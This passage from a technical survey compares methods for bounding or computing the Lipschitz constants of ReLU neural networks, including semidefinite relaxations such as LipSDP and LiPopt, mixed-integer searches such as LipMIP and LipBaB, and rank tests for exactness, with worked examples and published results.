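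The conversion loses nothing if all entries of the gradient have the same size. It overestimates by about 25% if the entries look like draws from a normal distribution, as one would expect in a dense random network. If only k of the d entries are nonzero and these have equal size, it overestimates by a factor of √(d/k). Converted bounds are therefore likely to be loosest for sparse networks, which suit LiPopt best.

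A Lipschitz bound for the maximum norm also holds for the Euclidean norm without a conversion factor, because the maximum norm of a vector never exceeds its Euclidean length. The resulting bound can still be too high by a factor of √d, as it is for the sum of d inputs. According to Xue and colleagues, experiments have shown that LipSDP gives tighter bounds than LiPopt in the Euclidean norm.

A small change to LipSDP makes the maximum-norm comparison fairer. Fazlyab and colleagues mention that their method also covers norms of the form √(xᵀPx). With P diagonal, the term ρ|d|² becomes μ1d1² + μ2d2² + …, with a separate multiplier for each input. If no coordinate of d exceeds 1 in absolute value, this term is at most the sum of the μ's, so the square root of that sum is a maximum-norm bound. Setting every μ equal to ρ recovers the converted bound, so the best choice of μ is never worse.

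For the two-neuron network, the best values are λ1 = λ2 ≈ 1.71, μ1 ≈ 4.12 and μ2 ≈ 1.71. The μ's add up to 3 + 2√2, whose square root is 1 + √2, the Shor bound. The same argument about vectors and balls shows that the LipSDP and Shor bounds agree for every network with one hidden layer. The Shor relaxation that Latorre and colleagues ran for comparison is therefore LipSDP adapted to the maximum norm, and for one hidden layer it is the right baseline for LiPopt.

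Other papers also derive semidefinite bounds directly for this norm. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) encloses all attainable gradients in a zonotope, the image of a box under a linear map, and then maximizes the sum of absolute values over it. It shows this last step is equivalent to the Grothendieck problem, which asks for the largest value of xᵀAy over vectors x and y with entries ±1. By Grothendieck's inequality, the semidefinite relaxation overestimates this value by a factor of less than 1.783. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* uses the same inequality for the maximum norm.

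With one hidden layer, the gradients allowed by the box formulation form such a zonotope, so the formulation's Shor relaxation is less than 1.783 times the box value at any width. LiPopt-2 has no comparable guarantee, since its bound on the sign-pattern networks discussed earlier exceeds the Shor bound by a factor that grows with network size. The 2021 paper also gives a linear-programming relaxation that takes linear time. On the two-neuron network it gives 3, as does the simplest option, which encloses the zonotope in an axis-aligned box.

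The semidefinite hierarchy of Chen and colleagues also works directly in the maximum norm, but its treatment of depth is not always tighter than LipSDP's. Their small matrices give at least 8 for the four-neuron network followed by another ReLU, whose true constant is 6. LipSDP with one multiplier per input gives exactly 6. If z is the change in the last neuron's input and r the change in its output, then

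z² − r² = (z−r)² + 2r(z−r) ≥ 0,

so the last ReLU cannot raise the bound of 6 that the Shor relaxation gives for the first layer.

### Faster versions of LipSDP

The main obstacle for LipSDP on deep networks is its single large matrix. Each constraint involves only two consecutive layers, so most blocks of this matrix are zero. Xue and colleagues use this sparsity in Chordal-LipSDP, which replaces the matrix with one smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers without changing the bound. For their largest network, with 50 layers, 50 neurons per hidden layer and two inputs, 49 matrices with at most 100 rows each replace one with 2,452 rows.

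LiPopt cannot split its program this way, because each term of the norm-gradient polynomial contains a derivative from every hidden layer. Xue and colleagues tested 50 random networks with widths from 10 to 50 and depths from 5 to 50, and found Chordal-LipSDP much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers. Below about 10 layers it may not be faster, because the small matrices have to match where they overlap.

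LipDiff (2024) keeps the matrix whole and rewrites the program so that first-order methods can solve it. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, judge that semidefinite methods still scale much worse than the layer product, even after these improvements. They therefore compute valid multipliers by formula instead of searching for the best ones.

Their starting point is ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), which processes the layers one after another. The original version solves a small semidefinite program at each layer, and ECLipsE-Fast replaces it with a formula. Starting from M₁ = I, it computes for each hidden layer k

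Λₖ = I/σₖ and Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ,

where σₖ is the largest eigenvalue of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ. If W is the output weight matrix and M the last matrix in the sequence, the bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. In the two-neuron network, W₁W₁ᵀ = 2I, so Λ₁ = ½I and M₂ = ½I. The bound is √(2|c|²) = 2.

ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier, which can loosen the bound. Syed and Hu propose four alternatives. One of them, ECLipsE-GC, replaces σₖ with the sum of the absolute values in each neuron's row of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ, so the multipliers can differ between neurons. The table compares the Euclidean bounds on the original two-neuron network and on the version that scales the first neuron by 10.

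| Method | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2 | 14.2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2 | 10.1 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2 | 7.85 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 2 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2 | 2 |

The differences are smaller on larger networks. On four MNIST classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, Syed and Hu's best formula lowers the ECLipsE-Fast bound by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.79 to 17.32 at width 100. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-GC lowers the bound from 74.57 to 67.64 and takes less time because it computes no eigenvalues for the hidden layers. No formula gives the smallest bound on every network. ECLipsE-GC gives a larger bound than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four MNIST networks, so Syed and Hu suggest computing all the bounds and keeping the smallest.

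Kuang and colleagues asked how much of the gain comes from scaling alone. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by it changes the layer product but not the function. They searched for the scaling that minimizes this product on an MNIST network with three layers of width 100.

| Method | Euclidean bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 26.78 | |
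| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 286 s |

Rescaling closes 54% of the gap between the layer product and ECLipsE in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues did not run the full LipSDP, but they expect it to take several times longer than ECLipsE. They retrained this network, so these values can't be used to compare ECLipsE with Syed and Hu's formulas.

### Which methods use local information

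The bounds in both tables are global and depend only on the weights. LipSDP can also bound the Lipschitz constant over a region of inputs, as LiPopt does, by narrowing each neuron's slope range. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) states the matrix inequality with separate slope limits for each neuron and obtains the limits by propagating input bounds through the network. On the earlier ball around (−3, 0), both neurons of the two-neuron network stay off, so all the limits are 0. The quadratic inequality then forces q = 0, and the bound is 0. ECLipsE also has a local version.

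Even with narrowed slope ranges, LipSDP treats the neurons separately, whereas HR-d can in principle exclude combinations of derivatives that occur at no input. For example, the Lipschitz constant of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x−1) is 1 on an interval that contains both switching points, but LipSDP and the box formulation both give a bound of 2.

Dividing the region into smaller pieces would separate such neurons but require solving many more programs. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Biertümpfel and co-authors that uses the semidefinite program inside an exponential-time algorithm to reduce the looseness caused by ignoring the biases.

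## How do they compare with exact mixed-integer methods?

LipSDP, LiPopt and HR-d give upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant but do not measure how far those bounds are above it. For small ReLU networks, exact methods can find the constant itself. Because a ReLU's derivative is 0 or 1, these methods can search over activation patterns, ruling out large groups of patterns at once.

### Integer variables and branch and bound

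A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Solvers handle it by branch and bound. For example, suppose both variables must be 0 or 1 in the earlier linear program, which maximizes s1 + s2 subject to s1 + 2·s2 ≤ 2. If they could take any value between 0 and 1, the maximum would be 1.5, at s1 = 1 and s2 = ½. Since s2 is fractional, the solver splits the problem into two branches. With s2 = 0, the linear program gives 1, at (1, 0). With s2 = 1, the constraint forces s1 = 0, and the value is again 1. Every allowed solution lies in one of the two branches, so the maximum is exactly 1.

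On larger problems the solver keeps splitting and tracks a lower and an upper bound on the maximum. The lower bound is the value of the best whole-number solution so far, and the upper bound is the largest bound among the open branches. The solver discards any branch whose bound does not exceed the lower bound. With n binary variables there may be 2ⁿ branches, so the method is fast only if it discards most of them early.

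### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis write the dual norm of the gradient as the objective of a mixed-integer program. The inputs must lie in a bounded polytope, such as a ball in the maximum norm.

LipMIP first computes a range for every neuron's input by passing intervals through the network. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, a binary variable a becomes its derivative through two linear constraints:

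l(1−a) ≤ z ≤ h·a.

They force z to be at least 0 when a = 1 and at most 0 when a = 0, so a can take either value when z = 0.

The program also has to multiply a by other quantities. If r lies between m and M, the product q = a·r satisfies

m·a ≤ q ≤ M·a and r − M(1−a) ≤ q ≤ r − m(1−a).

These constraints give q = 0 when a = 0 and q = r when a = 1. If r is the neuron's input, q is the ReLU's output, and if r is the gradient arriving from later layers, q is the result of one step of the backward pass. LipMIP unrolls the whole backward pass this way, alternating between products with binary variables and multiplications by weight matrices. It uses further binary variables to encode the absolute values in the norm.

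Take the two-neuron network on the ball of radius 1 around the origin. Both neurons' inputs range from −2 to 2, and the gradient is (a1+a2, a1−a2). All four activation patterns occur in this ball, with the same sums of absolute values as on the whole plane (2, 2, 2 and 0), so trying all four gives the constant, 2. Branch and bound needs less work. The first gradient entry is never negative, but the second can have either sign, so the program needs a binary variable s for that sign and a variable w for the absolute value:

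w ≤ (a1−a2) + 2(1−s) and w ≤ −(a1−a2) + 2s.

The objective is a1 + a2 + w. With fractional values allowed, a1 = a2 = 1, s = ½ and w = 1 give 3. Splitting on s solves the problem by lowering the bound to 2, since the objective is at most 2·a1 when s = 1 and at most 2·a2 when s = 0.

For networks in general position, the maximum of LipMIP's program equals the Lipschitz constant on a small open neighbourhood of the polytope. For other networks, LipMIP can overestimate the constant exactly as the input-linked polynomial problem does, because both allow the same combinations of inputs and derivatives.

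### How far the other estimators were off

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of other estimators of Lipschitz constants in the maximum norm. They tested networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, on balls of radius 0.1. They also tested networks trained on synthetic data, with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, on the whole unit cube.

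| Method | Guarantee | Error, digits | Time | Error, synthetic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | none | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
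| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | under 1 ms | +997% | under 1 ms |

LipLP solves the same problem as LipMIP but lets the integer variables take fractional values. FastLip propagates intervals through the backward pass, and CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients using extreme-value statistics. The standard deviation of LipMIP's running times is about as large as their mean.

The ranking of the upper bounds depends on the region. In a small ball, intervals fix many derivatives, so LipLP and FastLip do well. On the whole cube, few derivatives are fixed, and LipSDP, which ignores the region, gives the best upper bound. Part of LipSDP's error comes from converting from the Euclidean norm, which multiplies its bound by 28 for the digit networks and by 3.2 for the synthetic ones. Its errors are therefore weak evidence about semidefinite bounds built for the maximum norm.

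The errors in the sampled values help in interpreting the polynomial experiments, which had only sampled lower bounds to compare with. An error of −42% means that the true constant is 1.7 times the sampled value, and −33% means 1.5 times. On the random networks with one hidden layer, the HR-2 bound was 1.3 to 1.5 times the sampled bound. Sampling error alone could explain a gap of that size, but the networks differ and nothing shows that it does.

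Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the Lipschitz constant during training. The estimators' absolute errors grew as training went on, so a trend in an estimate may not reflect a trend in the constant. Penalizing large weights left the constant higher than training with no penalty did, although one might expect the penalty to lower it. Adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, kept the constant lowest.

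### Branching on the polynomial problem itself

LipMIP replaces every product with linear constraints. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, keep the products and obtain a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. Its conditions on each neuron are

u ∈ {0, 1} and (u − ½)z ≥ 0,

where z is the neuron's input. These are the conditions that Chen and colleagues use, with the equation u(u−1) = 0 written as a whole-number requirement. The objective follows a test direction forward through the layers. For the two-neuron network it is the norm-gradient polynomial grouped by neuron.

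The two approaches start from almost the same problem but tighten its relaxation differently. Chen and colleagues raise the relaxation order for at least some variables, while Sbihi and colleagues use a solver that splits on the binary variables.

Sbihi and colleagues add a second problem that bounds the constant from below. It requires (u − ½)z to be strictly positive, so it admits only patterns that occur on an open region. The true constant lies between the maxima of the two problems, and both equal it for networks in general position. The lower problem alone is exact under the weaker condition that the inputs where some neuron switches have measure zero.

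Their example writes x − 1 as ReLU(x−1) − ReLU(1−x). Both neurons switch at x = 1, so the upper problem gives 2. The lower problem excludes that point and gives the true constant, 1.

Solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so Sbihi and colleagues require (u − ½)z ≥ ε instead. This gives a lower bound that rises in steps as ε shrinks and reaches the strict problem's value at some positive ε. If ε is too large, the constraints can exclude some of the network's linear regions. For ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x−1), whose constant is 1, the problem gives 1 for ε up to ½ and 0 beyond that, because the interval where the slope is 1 is then too short to satisfy the constraints. For global constants of networks without biases, any positive ε works, since scaling up an input scales up every neuron's input. Sbihi and colleagues report no numerical experiments, so it is unclear whether their quadratic form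 is faster to solve than LipMIP's linear one.

### LipBaB

A general-purpose solver splits on the variable its branching rules select. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) instead uses a branch-and-bound search designed for Lipschitz constants. It divides the input space into polytopes and handles every p-norm.

For each polytope, LipBaB marks neurons as on, off or undecided, and gives undecided neurons the derivative interval [0, 1]. Multiplying these intervals by the weight matrices yields an interval for every gradient entry. Replacing each entry with the largest absolute value in its interval gives a vector (or a matrix, if the network has several outputs) whose norm, the dual norm in the vector case, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over that polytope. LipBaB then splits the polytope with the largest bound along the surface where one undecided neuron switches. It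 uses a linear program to check that each part is nonempty, and runs further checks to fix other neurons that the cut has settled. When the polytope with the largest bound has no undecided neurons left, its gradient is constant and its bound is the exact Lipschitz constant.

On the two-neuron network, the search needs two cuts. The third column of the table gives the interval bounds, next to the bounds that two other relaxations would give on the same pieces.

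| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Intervals | Linear bounds | Shor relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | undecided | 3 | 3 | 2.41 |
| on | undecided | 3 | 2 | 2.31 |
| off | undecided | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| on | on | 2 | not needed | 2 |
| on | off | 2 | not needed | 2 |

In the second row, the gradient with neuron 1 on is (1+u2, 1−u2). Intervals bound the two entries separately by 2 and 1, which gives 3. Linear bounds keep track of u2, which cancels in the sum, so they give 2. The Shor relaxation (order 1) starts from the best bound but needs the second cut, because it is still not tight when neuron 2 is undecided. Order 2 reaches 2 without any cut.

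A network with p linear regions leads to at most 2p − 1 subproblems, because every cut produces two nonempty parts. Here p is 4, so the limit is 7 and the search uses 5.

LipBaB describes its polytopes with strict inequalities, so it does not need general position. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both neurons can be on only if x > 0 and x < 0, so the search excludes that pattern and correctly returns 1, while LipMIP and the input-linked problem give 2. In practice, the solver checks constraints only to within a tolerance, 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that the solver may occasionally accept an empty region, which can push the reported value above the true constant.

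They ran LipBaB on Google Colab notebooks with small classifiers. These are the results for the maximum norm:

| Layer sizes | Region | First bound | Exact value | Time to exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 3 | [0, 1]⁴ | 14.7 | 12.6 | 0.06 s |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | [0, 0.1]¹⁰ | 25.2 | 16.3 | 0.27 s |
| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | [0, 0.1]¹⁰ | 183.0 | 72.3 | 3.0 s |
| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | [0, 0.1]¹⁰ | 272.4 | 39.1 | 60 s |

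On the largest network, the first interval bound was seven times too high. After 19 seconds, the search had produced a bound of 63, which was provably at most twice the true constant.

### Larger networks and early stopping

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, aim for good upper bounds on networks that exact methods cannot finish. They use the linear bounds in the table above. Suppose a neuron is undecided and the gradient J arriving from later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying J by the neuron's derivative gives a value between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). An interval method gives only the upper bound 1.5. Shi and colleagues use the line ½(J + 1.5), which is never below max(J, 0) on this range and equals 0.75 at J = 0. They prove that no other valid line is tighter anywhere inside the range.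 Because the bound is linear in J, the method preserves cancellation between neurons when it moves to earlier layers.

The comparison used fully connected networks with 16 inputs and concerned the Lipschitz constant around one input point, for the maximum norm. The time limit was 1,000 seconds for LipMIP and LipSDP and 60 seconds for LipBaB.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Layer product | LipMIP | LipBaB | LipSDP, converted | Linear bounds, no branching |
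|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24.3 | 12.1 (exact) | 12.1 (exact) | 21.5 | 12.3 |
| 64 | 33.0 | 102.6 (stopped) | 30.6 (stopped) | 27.3 | 17.5 |
| 128 | 49.4 | 456.9 (stopped) | 73.7 (stopped) | no result | 35.7 |

A search stopped early still returns a valid upper bound, but the bound can be useless. With 128 neurons per layer, LipMIP's bound after 1,000 seconds is nine times the product of layer norms, which takes no measurable time to compute. The linear program probably starts so high because its neuron ranges widen with every layer. Linear bounds took about seven seconds to compute, and up to a minute of branching lowered them to 16.3 and 28.7 for the two larger networks.

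Shi and colleagues also bounded convolutional networks on standard image datasets. For a six-layer network on TinyImageNet, their bound averages about 25,000, compared with 87 million for the layer product, and takes 137 seconds per image to compute. No exact value is available for a network of that size, so it is unknown how loose the bound is.

A 2025 paper by Shi and other co-authors, separate from the 2022 paper, extends branch and bound to general nonlinearities in network verification. Kuang and colleagues list it among the exact methods for Lipschitz constants.

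### Exact values as a yardstick

The newest of these searches, *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026), generalizes LipBaB to every continuous piecewise linear network, including those with max pooling or GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of neurons. On four ReLU networks from the LipBaB paper, it reproduced the published constants to more than ten decimal places.

Splittgerber compared exact Euclidean Lipschitz constants with LipSDP bounds on networks trained on tabular data. For a ReLU network trained on wine quality data, with two hidden layers of 12 neurons, the exact constant is 1.74 and LipSDP-Neuron gives 1.84, which is 6% higher. The gap is larger for a GroupSort network trained on the abalone dataset, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Its exact constant is 4.49, and a version of LipSDP adapted to GroupSort gives 8.83.

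The exact values also show that the invalid variant, LipSDP-Network, can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. It returns 1.30 on the same wine network, where the true value is 1.74, and 5,895 on a bike-sharing network whose constant is 10,802. The counterexamples of Pauli and colleagues would lead one to expect such errors. The best-looking result in the comparison, a LipSDP value of 11.22 against an exact 11.21 on the ReLU abalone network, comes from the same variant, so it is not evidence that a valid semidefinite bound would be nearly exact.

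Lower bounds from sampling can also be checked against exact constants. Five million grid points gave a lower bound of 1.68 on the small wine network, 4% below the true constant. On a GroupSort network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, the same number of points gave 1.63, while the true constant is 4.23. Both networks have only 11 inputs.

A good lower bound reduces memory use but not the number of iterations. The search always splits the piece with the largest upper bound, so it has to split every piece whose bound exceeds the true constant, whatever lower bound it starts from. The lower bound only removes waiting pieces that the search would never have reached.

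The exact constants took from seconds to hours. The bike-sharing network, with 44 hidden neurons, needed almost 11 hours. A ReLU network for wine quality with 48 hidden neurons was unfinished after 12. LipBaB solved a network with 90 hidden neurons in a minute, but only on a cube of side 0.1. Splittgerber measured the effect of the region on the larger GroupSort network:

| Region for each input | Exact constant | Time |
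|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

A small input region overlaps fewer of the network's linear pieces, so the mixed-integer search ends sooner. Kuang and colleagues add that local constants can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time when the radius is small enough, but that bound propagation becomes uninformative on large regions.

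### Branching or raising the order

In the worst case, both approaches take exponential time to reach the exact value, as the hardness results suggest. Branch and bound may have to visit nearly every linear region. The full moment hierarchy on ±1 variables is guaranteed to be exact only at an order where its moment matrix has as many rows as there are sign patterns.

Branching solves many small problems, one after another or in parallel, and each cut can improve the bound a little. Raising the order of the hierarchy instead replaces one program with a much larger one, which gives no improvement if it doesn't fit in memory. But branching on a large network is also slow. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, fixing 10 neurons in every combination gives up to 1,024 subproblems. At 48 minutes each, the time the Shor relaxation needed, solving all 1,024 would take 34 days on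 one machine.

Branch and bound returns a lower bound as soon as it has solved one piece exactly, so a user who stops it early can see how large the remaining error is, and it can later continue from where it stopped. A moment relaxation returns only an upper bound, but that bound is better than the one branch and bound starts with. For one hidden layer, the Shor relaxation stays within a fixed factor of the box formulation's value, while an interrupted mixed-integer search has no comparable guarantee and its upper bound can exceed the layer product.

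| Method | Norms | Inputs | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 1-norm, maximum norm, some others | bounded polytope | ReLU |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | 1-norm, Euclidean, maximum norm | local or global | ReLU |
| LipBaB and ExLipBaB | every p-norm | local or global | ReLU; ExLipBaB: all piecewise linear |
| LiPopt | maximum norm | local or global | slopes between 0 and 1 |
| HR-d | maximum norm in the experiments | ball | ReLU |

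LiPopt covers smooth activations such as the ELU, for which the exact searches have no finite set of gradients to check. But the exact searches account for the network's biases, which LiPopt's global bound cannot do.

### No shared test

None of these papers on exact methods runs LiPopt or HR-d. Jordan and Dimakis compare LipMIP with LipSDP and several fast estimators, Splittgerber compares with LipSDP, and Sbihi and colleagues report no experiments. Shi and colleagues and Bhowmick and colleagues both describe LiPopt as a method for differentiable activations, although its box bound also holds for ReLU networks. Latorre and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compare their own bounds with sampled gradients.

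The published numbers do not give the true error of LiPopt or HR-d on any trained network, except where the sampled bound is close, as on the pruned digit classifier. They also do not show which approach is faster at equal accuracy, because the networks, regions and machines all differ. LipSDP appears in both groups of experiments, but its numbers cannot be used to compare the groups when they include a conversion between norms.

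A direct comparison looks feasible for the smallest deep networks of Chen and colleagues, which have 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. LipBaB solved a slightly larger network in 0.3 seconds, though on a much smaller region than their ball of radius 10. An exact search looks unlikely to finish on their networks with 80 inputs and 80 neurons, because the ball may contain all 2⁸⁰ activation patterns, in which case the search would finish only if its bounds excluded almost all of them.

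## When can a relaxation's bound be trusted as exact or nearly exact?

A bound can be valid without being close to the Lipschitz constant, or close without being exact. The two-neuron network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, which can be found by trying its four activation patterns by hand. Its Shor bound of 2.41 is therefore valid but loose, and its order-2 bound of 2 is exact. On a larger network the true constant is unknown, so one has to inspect the solver's optimal moment matrix to establish exactness, rely on a theorem to establish closeness, and check the solver's arithmetic to establish validity.

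### The rank test

If a solver returns a first-order moment matrix of rank 1, each entry is a product of two coordinates of a single point, and the conditions on averages become conditions on that point. The point satisfies the constraints and p equals the bound there, so the bound is exact.

At higher orders, the moment matrix may describe an average over several points. For constraints of degree at most 2, Lasserre's general test compares the rank of the order-d moment matrix with the rank of its order-(d−1) block, whose rows correspond to monomials of degree at most d−1. If the ranks are equal, the larger matrix is a flat extension of the smaller one. The bound is then exact, and linear algebra recovers as many maximizers as the rank.

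Equal ranks mean that every column for a monomial of degree d is a linear combination of columns for lower-degree monomials. Each combination gives a polynomial equation, and the common solutions of these equations are the points of a true distribution with the given moments. The localizing matrices ensure that these points satisfy the constraints. The objective cannot exceed the bound at any of the points, and its average over them equals the bound, so it equals the bound at each point.

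The two-neuron network passes this test at order 2. With all variables equal to ±1, an optimal solution that gives weight to every maximizer has rank 4 at both orders. Its columns satisfy t1 = 1 and

s1s2 = s1 + s2 − 1, t2s1 = 1 + t2 − s1, t2s2 = t2 + s2 − 1.

These factor into (1−s1)(1−s2) = 0, (t2+1)(s1−1) = 0 and (t2−1)(s2−1) = 0. The solutions for (t2, s1, s2) are (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Three activation patterns appear in these solutions, and they are exactly the patterns whose gradients have dual norm 2.

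A bound can be exact even when the rank test fails. For the earlier network with four inputs and four neurons, the Shor relaxation gives exactly 6, and turning on any three neurons attains this value, so there are several optimal solutions. Interior-point solvers tend to return an average of these solutions. Here the averaged matrix has rank 4, while the order-1 test requires rank 1. A tiny random change to the objective usually makes the optimal solution unique. Any candidate point can then be checked without trusting the solver, by evaluating the original p there.

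The recovered point solves the polynomial problem, but that problem may overestimate the Lipschitz constant. In the box formulation, the point contains only a direction and an activation pattern, so one still has to find an input that produces the pattern. In the input-linked formulation, the point includes an input, but several neurons may switch at that input, as they do at x = 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

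### Why finite convergence does not settle the matter

Jiawang Nie proved in 2014 that the moment hierarchy reaches the exact maximum at some finite order for almost all choices of the problem's coefficients. Lasserre's statement of the theorem requires the second-order condition on p described earlier, linearly independent gradients of the active constraints, and a positive multiplier for each active inequality.

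The input-linked formulation violates the second-order condition on practically every network. Its objective p contains the derivatives and the test direction but not the input x. If the steepest gradient occurs on a region with nonempty interior, x can move inside that region without changing p, so the maximizers are not isolated. Network problems are therefore exceptional among polynomial problems, and Nie's theorem does not cover them, although the hierarchy may still be exact at a finite order.

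The rank test is also harder to pass when the input can vary. No small set of points has the same moments as an average over a whole region of inputs, so the ranks generally keep growing. Adding a small linear term in x to the objective would select one input from the region. The problem is less severe when the objective depends on the input.

### A worst-case input for a local problem

Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, treat such an objective. For a ReLU network G with one hidden layer and a fixed input x̄, they compute the largest Euclidean change |G(x) − G(x̄)| over all x within Euclidean distance ε of x̄. They call this the local Lipschitz constant, although it is not a ratio. Dividing it by ε gives a lower bound on the constant as defined here, because one of the two inputs is always x̄. For ReLU(x) with x̄ = −1 and ε = 2, the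 largest change is 1 and the ratio is ½, although the slope reaches 1 inside the interval [−3, 1].

Their certificates use the ReLU's polynomial description. For neuron j with input zⱼ and output yⱼ, let rⱼ = yⱼ − zⱼ. Then yⱼ ≥ 0, rⱼ ≥ 0 and yⱼrⱼ = 0, so the vector v that lists 1, all the r's and all the y's has no negative entries. A matrix Q is copositive if uᵀQu ≥ 0 for every vector u with no negative entries. Each copositive Q, called a copositive multiplier, therefore gives an inequality vᵀQv ≥ 0 that holds at every network input.

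Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is itself a hard problem (co-NP-complete). Ebihara and colleagues therefore restrict Q to matrices without negative entries, which amounts to using the products yⱼyₖ ≥ 0, yⱼrₖ ≥ 0 and rⱼrₖ ≥ 0 for all pairs of neurons, along with y ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0 themselves. They prove that these multipliers include two earlier families, among them one that Fazlyab and co-authors used for network verification. That family contains the pairwise inequality

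(yⱼ − yₖ)((zⱼ − zₖ) − (yⱼ − yₖ)) ≥ 0,

whose left side equals yⱼrₖ + yₖrⱼ when yⱼrⱼ = yₖrₖ = 0. In LipSDP-Network, the y's and r's stand for differences between two inputs and may be negative, which is why the inequality fails there.

A single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(x), shows what the semidefinite program looks for. Around x̄ = 1 with ε = 2, the output y satisfies

4 − (y−1)² = [4 − (x−1)²] + 2(y−x) − 2y(y−x) + (y−x)².

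On the right-hand side, the bracket is nonnegative in the ball, y − x is nonnegative, y(y − x) is zero, and the last term is a square. The change is therefore at most 2, and x = 3 attains this bound.

Around x̄ = −1 with the same ε, the program also gives 2, through the identity

4 − y² = [4 − (x+1)²] + 2y − 2y(y−x) + (x+1−y)²,

but the true change is only 1. The program accepts an equal mixture of (x, y) = (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Neither pair lies on the ReLU's graph, but the mixture satisfies every condition on average.

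### The dual test for exactness

The dual of this program maximizes over a matrix H with rows for 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs. H is a first-order moment matrix, and the nonnegative entries of Q become conditions such as E[yⱼrₖ] ≥ 0. The two programs have the same optimal value. If the optimal H has rank 1, its first column contains an input x* and a vector y*. The conditions force y* to be the network's true hidden-layer output at x*, so the bound is exact and x* is a worst-case input.

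Ebihara and colleagues point out that this conclusion does not follow for the two earlier families of multipliers. Those families have fewer multipliers, so the dual has fewer conditions and a rank-1 solution need not lie on the ReLU's graph.

This test, too, can fail when the bound is exact, as it can for the single neuron around x̄ = 1. The pairs (3, 3) and (−1, −1) both give a change of 2, and an equal mixture of them satisfies all the averaged conditions, so a solver may return a rank-2 matrix. The pair (−1, −1) is spurious because ReLU(−1) is 0.

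### Shrinking the network first

For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the multiplier matrix has 1,001 rows, and Ebihara and colleagues judge the program intractable. They therefore shrink the network first. They compute a range for each neuron's input, as Latorre and colleagues do for the maximum norm, and remove the neurons that cannot switch between off and on within the ball. Neurons that stay off contribute nothing and neurons that stay on are linear, so the smaller network equals the original at every input in the ball.

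At ε = 0.1, this leaves 26 of the 500 neurons for an image of the digit 2. The multiplier matrix shrinks to 53 rows, and the dual matrix shrinks from 1,285 rows to 811. Either the full or the reduced program can give the tighter bound, but only the reduced one was small enough to solve.

| | Random network | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, neurons, outputs | 3, 6, 3 | 784, 500, 10 |
| Neurons in the program | 6 | 26 |
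| Upper bound on the change | 0.1088 | 0.1416 |
| Change at the recovered input | 0.1088 | 0.1416 |
| Solving time | 0.05 s | 2,289 s |

In both cases the dual matrix had numerical rank 1, and evaluating the original network at the recovered input confirmed the bound to four digits. The result also certifies the image's classification. The score for 2 exceeds the next score by 0.2101, so the class cannot change unless the output moves by at least 0.2101/√2, about 0.1485.

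This is strong evidence, but only for one image and a small ball. A change of 0.1 in every pixel, the largest that Chen and colleagues tested, has Euclidean length 2.8, 28 times the radius here. Many more neurons can switch at that radius. An exact search might also handle 26 undecided neurons, since LipMIP solved networks with 784 inputs and 60 hidden neurons in about a minute, although it did so for the maximum norm. Ebihara and colleagues plan to extend their method to that norm.

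### Grothendieck's constant for one hidden layer

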